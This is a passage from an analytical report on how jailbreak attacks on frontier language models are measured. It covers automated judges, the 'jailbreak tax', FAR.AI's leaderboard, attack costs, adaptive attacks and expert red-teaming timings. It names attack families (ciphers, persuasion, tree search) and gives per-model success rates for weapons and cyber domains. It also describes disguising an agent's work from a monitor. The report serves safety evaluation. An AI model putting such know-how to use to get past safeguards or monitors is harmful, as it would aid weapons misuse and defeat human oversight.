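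HarmBench's standard is better for finding out whether safety training failed, while StrongREJECT's comes closer to measuring what an attacker gains. An answer can meet either standard and still be wrong. "Convincing" is a judgement about how an answer reads, and a language model, or a person without training in the subject, may find a wrong answer about chemistry convincing.

### How judges are built and checked

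Most judges today are language models, either a general model given grading instructions or a smaller model trained for the task. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B to match GPT-4's verdicts. In each of 15 rounds, they compared the two models' verdicts on thousands of responses, added the disagreements to the training examples, and trained the smaller model again.

Researchers check a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's labels on a sample of responses. On HarmBench's sample, the trained judge agreed with people 93% of the time, the best existing GPT-4 judge 88%, and a phrase check 70%. Mazeika and colleagues also tested edge cases, including random harmless paragraphs. The phrase check correctly rejected only 28% of these, presumably because they contained no refusal.

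Souly and colleagues collected 1,361 responses and took the median score of five people for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, some of the judges compared as follows:

| Judge | Average bias | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
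| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with marking instructions | +0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The last column is the rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order. The phrase check tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, so it could not be used even to tell which attacks were better.

Timm and colleagues use a more demanding judge for FAR.AI's tests. A model scores each response on compliance, relevance to the request, and how many items it contains from a list of harmful details prepared for that request. The response must pass on all three to count as a successful jailbreak. On a set of 600 responses, the judge's verdicts matched the human labels 89% of the time. It counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful responses as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

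The human labels are themselves uncertain. Two people labelled a fifth of FAR.AI's sample independently, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The labellers were red-teamers without subject expertise, so they could check whether a response was specific and consistent but not whether it would work.

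Given its judge's error rates, FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely to be too low than too high. An attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% if the judge missed successes at its average rate, below the 75% that Timm and colleagues require. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a perfect attack would score about 67%. Ten jailbreaks did pass the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3, so the judge presumably misses fewer of the blatant answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence of safety in biology than in cybersecurity, where the judge missed 11% of successes.

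### Why some studies trust judges and others don't

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion about judges. The paper tested four published judges, including HarmBench's, against 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Agreement between judges was also not much help in telling whether they were right, since on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

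*GuidedBench* (2025) found nearly the opposite. Three language models agreed with two human experts on 88.5 to 97.1% of 700 responses, while the experts agreed with each other on 93.4%.

The samples explain much of the difference. GuidedBench drew its 700 responses at random, which would include many easy cases, such as outright refusals. Coin Flip labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the sample, so it is not surprising that another judge misclassified many of them too. Coin Flip's result shows how judges perform on hard cases and is not an error rate for all responses.

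Responses that are hard to judge matter most when an attack makes many tries, because it keeps producing responses until the judge accepts one. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly accepts 2.3% of harmless ones, as FAR.AI's judge did. After 100 tries, the chance of at least one false success is about 90%, if the errors are independent. FAR.AI's own results are less affected, since a technique has to succeed on most of the requests. One attack in the Coin Flip study made up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, its reported success rate was the highest, but it was the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes. They recommend collecting several accepted responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

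Even newer judges can give very different success rates. *MultiBreak* (2026), a test built from multi-turn jailbreaks, used two recently released judges on the same models, and the success rates from the two judges differed by about 30% for two of the models.

### Comparing rates from different papers

A judge can make two equally safe models look different even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a formula. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge detects, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The expected measured rate is

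*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

In their example, an attack truly succeeds half the time on both models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The errors differ in kind, however:

| | Real successes detected | Failures wrongly accepted | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks clearly less safe, but the only difference is in how the judge classifies its responses. Something similar has happened with real models. Researchers who tested Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook its unusual way of responding safely for compliance.

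If researchers know *t* and *f* for each model, they can recover the true rate by subtracting *f* from the measured rate and dividing by *t* − *f*. For model B, that gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. Few studies report a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, so readers usually cannot make this correction.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the length at which a tester cuts off responses could change the success rate by up to 30% when the judge relied on phrase matching. They also found at least nine different ways of testing attacks in earlier papers, and concluded that the success rates in those papers were essentially impossible to compare.

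A fixed test such as HarmBench solves part of this problem, but only if researchers also use the same judge and count tries in the same way. A ten-point difference in success rate between two papers usually means very little. Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy, as long as the judge makes similar errors on each model.

### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may comply with a request but give a poor answer. Souly and colleagues found early evidence of this when they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, an open model trained without refusals. The jailbreaks could not make Dolphin more compliant, so any change in its scores had to come from a change in its ability. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusal in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

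Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss *The Jailbreak Tax* and defined it as

tax = (*normal accuracy* − *jailbroken accuracy*) / *normal accuracy*

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost under a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 80% of questions right and gets 60% right under a jailbreak, the tax is 25%. Measuring it requires questions that have known answers and that a model will refuse, so researchers instructed or trained models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers back. The tax on mathematics reached 92% for one attack, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, but was close to zero for some others. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax. In these tests, larger versions of Llama 3.1 lost about the same share of their accuracy as smaller ones.

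The most detailed study of recent models, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reaches a different conclusion about ability. The researchers, who all work at Anthropic, tested five Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty or from professional red-teamers, and 19 disguised the request with a cipher. The researchers phrased each question in ten ways and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would.

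Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the study, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, a drop of 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, working at maximum effort, lost 7.7% of its normal accuracy, a drop of 7.1 points.

| Question set | Benefit from reasoning | Haiku 4.5: normal → jailbroken | Opus 4.6 at maximum effort: normal → jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology knowledge) | 1 point | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
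| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 7 points | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| VCT (virology, text only) | 7 points | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 17 points | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 25 points | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |

The second column gives the average improvement when models reason before answering normal questions. Across all models, the tax was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP, which is mainly recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that processing a complicated jailbreak uses some of the capacity a model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this. With only five question sets, the pattern is suggestive at best.

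Most of Opus's average loss comes from CloningScenarios; its average loss on the other four sets was about 3.5%. The cloning questions are long, and the ciphers typically added nearly 16,000 tokens to them, compared with about 2,200 or fewer on the other sets. Jailbreaks that added more text generally caused larger losses.

Haiku often ran into trouble earlier because it could not decode some ciphers that Opus 4.5 could. This may help explain why Nikolić and colleagues found no benefit from greater ability. A cipher preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it, while rewording may lose information that no model can recover. The two studies also measured accuracy slightly differently. Nikolić and colleagues included only the questions that the jailbroken model answered, while Zhu and colleagues included every question.

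### What the measurements leave out

The Zhu study used harmless questions as stand-ins for harmful requests, and a jailbroken model may lose more or less ability on the harmful requests themselves. All five models came from one company. Most of the jailbreaks would not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the average loss of ability mostly reflects attacks that would fail. The large share of ciphers probably raises that average, since the stronger models lost much less ability under jailbreaks without ciphers.

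Multiple-choice questions can also hide some of the loss, because a model can get some right by guessing. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Measuring accuracy from 25% instead of zero raises Haiku's loss on WMDP from 33% to 47% and Opus's from about 2% to 3%, which further widens the gap between the models.

Results may differ on long tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals 30 open-ended biology tasks to complete as an agent that could search the web and delegate work to other agents. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with a range of 1.7% to 75.6%. For the ciphers, the researchers told the agent to keep its work disguised throughout so that a monitor could not simply read it, but it only partly complied. A skilled attacker might find an approach that lowers performance less.

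The 40% figure isn't a general rule for agents either. The cybersecurity jailbreak that OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol had a tax of less than 1% with blocking switched off.

### Whether safety cases can count on the tax

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. A developer might use one to argue that jailbreaks are tolerable because a jailbroken model is less capable and so less dangerous.

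This argument has some merit, particularly for long projects. A model that is right 95% of the time has about a 60% chance of getting ten independent steps right. If a jailbreak takes away 7.7% of its accuracy, the chance falls to about 27%.

An attacker can, however, look for the working jailbreak that reduces accuracy least. The strongest automated attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers on 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model, and reduced accuracy by less than 5%. With a loss of 2%, the chance of completing the ten steps would be about 49%, much closer to the original 60%.

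A percentage loss is also a poor measure of how dangerous the remaining ability is. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still did better on all five question sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. If Sonnet 4.5's normal ability would already worry a developer, the loss in Opus 4.6 is no reason to worry less. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and if the trend in the study continues, they will lose even less of their ability when jailbroken.

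Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on the tax in safety cases unless developers have measured it for the specific model, jailbreak and task, and the evidence supports this. The agentic result is a good reason to measure the tax more carefully on long tasks, but a developer who assumed a 40% loss from it would be counting on attackers' jailbreaks being no better than the researchers' first attempts.

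## Success rates of the same attacks on different models

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, so the best evidence on which models are easier to jailbreak comes from studies that run the same attacks on several models and score the results with the same judge. FAR.AI's leaderboard is the most detailed of these for weapons and hacking. A study from Italy covers a wider range of subjects but tests only Claude models.

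### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 components, which they adapted mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 add something to it, such as a persona, a disguise or a follow-up message. From more than 100 million valid combinations, the researchers drew 1,000 at random. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

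Running all 1,500 attacks on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers filtered them in three rounds. In each domain, an attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests, and then on half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the domain, where they had to meet the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The researchers ran the tests in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026.

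| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Each jailbreak in the table was universal in at least one of the five domains. For random search, the 95% confidence intervals are about 5.0 to 8.0% for Grok and 1.1 to 2.8% for Gemini, so the gap between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance.

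The expert's attacks worked far more often than the other set, but both seem to have exploited the same weaknesses. Their success rates across the five domains on Grok and Gemini had a correlation of 0.93. The expert's advantage came largely from leaving out components that rarely help.

Older models from the same companies gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.5 had more universal jailbreaks than Grok 4.3 under random search, even though its protection in biology had improved.

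### How many domains each jailbreak covered

Most of the jailbreaks from random search were universal in only one domain, and none were universal in biology on any of the four models. The expert found none in biology on Grok 4.5 either.

On average, $58 bought a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that was universal in at least one domain, and usually only one. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates the result when it says $58 was enough for an attack that got harmful information from the model "across every domain we tested".

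The safeguards outside the models probably explain why biology was different. Timm and colleagues sent each harmful request repeatedly without a jailbreak and recorded how often the developer's system blocked it before the model produced anything:

| Domain | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
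| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |

All four developers' systems blocked most of the biology requests before they reached the model. In cyber and explosives, the systems around Grok and Gemini blocked nothing, and both models had universal jailbreaks in those areas. But early blocking can't fully explain the differences between models, because OpenAI's system let almost all the chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, which still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry. The model's refusals or the checks on its output must have prevented one.

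Some models answered a few requests without a jailbreak. With ten tries at each request, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none. No model answered any of the 180 requests that openly stated a harmful aim.

### What zero successes in 1,000 shows

Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks in FAR.AI's pool are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws contain none of them is

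(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>

The search would miss every universal jailbreak about 37% of the time if *p* were 0.1%, but less than 2% of the time if *p* were 0.4%. The 95% upper bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is just under 0.4%. At that bound, a pool of 100 million combinations could contain nearly 400,000 universal jailbreaks, though many would be close copies of one another.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same pool. Timm and colleagues used static attacks, which are fixed in advance, and left out adaptive ones, which change in response to the model. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that got past Anthropic's classifiers in Zhu and colleagues' study, is adaptive. OpenAI's automated search found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity, so zero on the leaderboard does not mean that no universal jailbreaks exist.

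The result for Fable 5 also predates Anthropic's August revision of its biology classifier, so it is weak evidence of how the revised version would have done.

FAR.AI first screened the two strongest models at a medium reasoning level and the others at a higher one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference put the two strongest models at a disadvantage and does not explain the zeros.

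### The cost of finding a jailbreak

The simpler of FAR.AI's two cost estimates divides the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. For Grok 4.5, the average was $58 per jailbreak for 63 jailbreaks, which implies a total of about $3,650. The launch post gives an average of $24 for cyber alone.

The second method estimates what one attacker would pay to find a single jailbreak and then stop. The attacker tries random attacks on eight requests each and drops any that succeed on fewer than four. The rest go through a test on 103 requests, enough to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% fairly reliably. The expected cost is

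cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × (1/*w*) × *R*

where *c* is the price of one request, *s* is the share of attacks that pass the first test and *w* is the share that pass both. *R* is 1 when the successful attacks are all distinct and rises when they resemble one another. Ten versions of one trick are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated tricks, because an attacker who misses the trick misses all ten.

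Suppose a request costs one cent, 10% of attacks pass the first test, 1% pass both, and *R* is 1. Each attack then takes 17.5 requests on average, and the attacker has to try about 100 attacks. This costs $17.50. Without the first test, this would cost about $103.

Timm and colleagues' estimates by this method were:

| Model | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber | Biological |
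|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | $136 | $164 | $206 | Over $14,200 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | $393 | $316 | $581 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Cyber is the cheapest domain in which to attack Grok by the first method, but by the second it is the most expensive of the four domains where an attack succeeded. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to which domain is weakest. They are much more reliable for ranking the models, since Grok remained the cheapest to attack and Gemini the second cheapest under every set of assumptions the researchers tried.

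The figure of $14,200 is a lower bound for cases where the search found nothing. FAR.AI calculated it as if the pool held about three successes, the most it could plausibly have missed. The bound is the same for Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher bound.

Both methods count only the price of the requests, not the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit or the cost of opening new accounts after a developer bans the old ones, so the dollar figures are best read as a measure of relative difficulty.

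### Open-weight models

The leaderboard covers only closed models, which users access through the developer's own systems. In a separate test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, FAR.AI reported attack success rates of 98 to 100%. These rates are shares of requests, so they can't be compared directly with the leaderboard's counts of universal jailbreaks, but the model's own refusals very likely gave almost no protection against these attacks.

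Timm and colleagues relied on this weakness themselves. They had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write the harmful requests for the leaderboard and then answer them to produce a list of details for the judge to look for. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This setup realistically reflects what an attacker would face, but a gap between an open and a closed model on the index may come from the classifiers even if the two models refuse equally well.

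The index combines five tests, one of which uses common jailbreak techniques, and gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to jailbreaks than a good result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which tests only that resistance.

### Three Claude models under adaptive attack

Franco (2026) used both static and adaptive attacks in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. A separate AI model with its refusals removed wrote the adaptive and persuasive prompts. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

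| Attack family | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Tries several rewordings and develops the most promising | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement | Keeps rewriting a prompt after each refusal | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
| Persuasion | Rewrites the request once as a persuasive appeal | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises | Applies set changes, such as ciphers or role-play | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

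The figures for iterative refinement are rough, because Franco completed only part of that test. Fixed disguises, which are static, succeeded 97 times in almost 94,000 attempts on the two models. This fits FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for either of them with static attacks. Slightly more than half of tree search's successes on the two Fable models came at the first step, so the attacker often needed very little feedback.

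Only tree search and persuasion covered all three models in full. For these two families together, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1. By category, the rates were:

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, harassment and discrimination | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety, including self-harm and drugs | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
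| Fraud and other crime | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Misinformation and political harm | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent and culturally offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Fable 5 did best in eight of the ten categories. On some narrower subjects, the models did much worse than their averages. Attacks succeeded 46% of the time on Fable 5.1 for psychological manipulation, 27% of the time on Opus 4.8 for phishing and ransomware, and 22% of the time on Fable 5 for misinformation. Some of these subjects had only a few dozen requests, so small differences between them mean little.

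Many of the requests fall outside the areas that Anthropic's strictest classifiers protect. Cybersecurity is one of the protected areas, and both Fable models did far better than Opus 4.8 on it. Fable's wide safety margin probably accounts for much of that gap.

The most surprising result is that persuasion, which uses no feedback, succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. However, Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later and used a newer model to write the prompts, so better attacks may explain part of the increase, though probably not all of it. A stronger attacker should have done better on every subject, yet tree search succeeded on 5.5% of child-safety requests to Fable 5.1, compared with 10.2% for Fable 5. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco had not done so.

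Franco also points out that Opus 4.8 replied to 91% of the prompts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among the attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at similar rates on Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%), and slightly more often on Fable 5.1 (12.1%). The gap in persuasion remained, with success rates of 3.1% on Opus 4.8, 0.7% on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under tree search came largely from declining to engage. That is a fair description of the model itself, but an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed. Models normally refuse in words, so many of the empty replies may have come from classifiers, which are designed to block requests. The prompts that got a reply also differ between models, and those that got past Fable 5's safeguards may have been milder than the rest.

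The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 depends on how many of the five judges had to call a response harmful. Attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than on Opus 4.8 if Franco required at least three judges to agree, but slightly less often if fewer were required. Attacks succeeded least often on Fable 5 whether the rule required one judge or all five.

### Where the two studies agree

At first sight the results for Fable 5 conflict, since FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks and Franco confirmed 620 harmful responses across the four families of attack. The studies measured different things:

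| | Timm and colleagues | Franco |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,500 static combinations | Four families, two of them adaptive |
| Domains | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber | Ten broad categories of harm |
| Judge | One AI model, which scores each response on three measures | Five AI models, at least four of which must agree |
| Outside classifiers | Active | Probably active on the Fable models, but not studied separately |
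| Result | Number of attacks that work on at least 75% of a domain's requests | Share of attempts that get a harmful response |

A model can fail on many individual requests without having a universal jailbreak, especially when the attacker writes a new prompt for each request, as in most of Franco's tests. In cybersecurity, the only domain that both studies clearly cover, tree search and persuasion attacks got four harmful responses from Fable 5 in about 1,450 attempts.

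The data suggest that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are much easier to jailbreak with static attacks than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in every FAR.AI domain except biology, and that Grok is easier than Gemini. They also suggest that Fable 5 resists automated attacks better than Opus 4.8. The data do not show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak, because both scored zero on the leaderboard and Franco tested no OpenAI models. Nor do they support the assumption that each new version is safer than the last.

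### Known jailbreaks and longer conversations

0DIN counted far fewer known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 than on Claude Opus 4.7. This is encouraging, but developers can patch specific prompts once they are known, and a small rewording may get past such a patch. For this reason, Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of copying them.

0DIN's live ranking of 26 models listed GPT-5.4 as the most vulnerable, with 492 of 1,385 known jailbreaks succeeding (36%). Grok 4.20 was next with 465, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude 4.5 Haiku was fifth with 187. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini ranked between Grok and Claude, but they were tested on larger sets of jailbreaks, so their rates of 18% and 17% are not strictly comparable with the others.

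Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models against attacks made in a single message and over several messages. Single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time, one of the lower rates in the group, but attacks over several messages succeeded 24.7% of the time. The rate rose from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks on Amazon's three Nova models succeeded less often in longer conversations than in single messages. The models could therefore rank quite differently depending on which kind of attack is used.

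Success rates can also depend on a model's reasoning settings. Turning on reasoning for Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-message attacks by 45 percentage points. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their highest reasoning levels, so both models may be less resistant at lower levels than the leaderboard suggests.

### The models of November 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for several newer models. The company, which runs public red-teaming competitions, measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

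| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's model did worse than OpenAI's in both domains, as it had on FAR.AI's leaderboard in chemistry. The rates look low partly because they cover one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 at the chemical rates would succeed at least once about half the time on Astra and 95% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. Success here means getting a single harmful answer, which is far less than finding a universal jailbreak.

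Participants in Gray Swan's November competition did not know which models they were attacking. Their success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

A low attack success rate on a deployed model does not show whether the model's own training or an outside classifier stopped the attacks. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's Astra before its release, using plain requests and no jailbreaks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the outside biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, while versions with the full safeguards refused every time. Testing only the full system would have missed this gap in the model's training. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers.

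Safeguards can also change after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeated the same biology prompts on models from ten developers between 6 October and 5 November. Most results stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. A change that large could also affect how easily the model can be jailbroken, so a leaderboard entry from July may be out of date even if the model's name is the same.

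## What expert red-teaming and bug bounties show

Companies and governments use red-teaming and bug bounties to learn what attacks a skilled person would invent after studying a particular system, which a fixed collection of attacks cannot show. In red-teaming, people with permission try to break a system's safeguards and report the weaknesses. Bug bounties pay outsiders for the same work. The usual measure is how much time or effort it takes to find a jailbreak that works.

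### AISI's timings

AISI timed its experts as they jailbroke two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an attack that was already public. The second required a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours of expert work. Both attacks were universal within one domain, biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended.

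AISI describes this as a 40-fold difference. It compares only one search with another, though, and luck affects how long a search takes. Suppose that an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of searching. If two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second search takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + *r*)

For *r* = 40 that is about 2.4%, so the second system was probably harder to break. How much harder is very uncertain, because on the same assumption the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. The change in method is better evidence of progress than the ratio, because a public attack was enough to break the first system but not the second.

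Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to jailbreak. Times also vary within a single model. In Davies's example, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harms.

By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

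AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to find a universal jailbreak. But once one person finds one, others can use it until the developer notices and blocks it, and a well-funded group could easily afford seven hours of expert work. AISI sees much of the value of strong safeguards in the time they give governments and defenders to prepare, because they can delay a dangerous ability from becoming cheap and widely available.

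### Investment or capability

When Davies started in the field, some people expected smarter models to understand their situation too well to be talked into giving harmful answers. AISI has not seen strong evidence of this. It attributes most of the improvement to the effort companies put into building, testing and deploying defences.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with AISI as a sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules they had been given. The models worked as agents with simulated tools, in roles such as shopping assistant. Participants succeeded more than 60,000 times, and every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

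The organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models and compared the results with the models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science. AISI calculated an *R*² of 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, for example, were about equally capable but differed considerably in how often attacks succeeded.

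These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. An *R*² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and with 19 models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The data are therefore consistent with no relationship or with a fairly strong one. In addition, many of the attacks were prompt injections hidden in third-party material. These succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, which are closer to jailbreaks.

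Davies's timings are more convincing because they come from a single model, so differences in capability cannot explain why the biology search took about 30 times as long. Most of the gap probably comes from companies' investment in extra monitoring for biology. Another possible reason, which AISI mentions, is that developers can more easily defend a subject with few harmless uses.

Newer results from OpenAI allow a similar comparison between models. GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's hacking tests, but it refused far more of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts. OpenAI ran these on the models alone, without outside classifiers:

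| Share of jailbreak attempts refused | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 79.8% | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The table exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the training data, so the new models had not simply learned to recognise the attacks. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three, refused more cyber attempts than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, although OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's scores reflect a general tendency to refuse.

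Both comparisons support AISI's claim that targeted work matters more than general ability. Neither measures investment directly, because companies have not published what they spend on safeguards for each model and domain. Greater capability can also help an attacker, who may be able to communicate with a strong model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system cannot interpret.

### Expert results by model

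The main results for recent models are:

| Model | Searchers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | Universal jailbreak in cyber after six hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Other outside red-teamers | Jailbreaks found, and the verified severe ones blocked at launch |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Bug bounty participants | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | AISI | Universal jailbreaks in cyber in every round |
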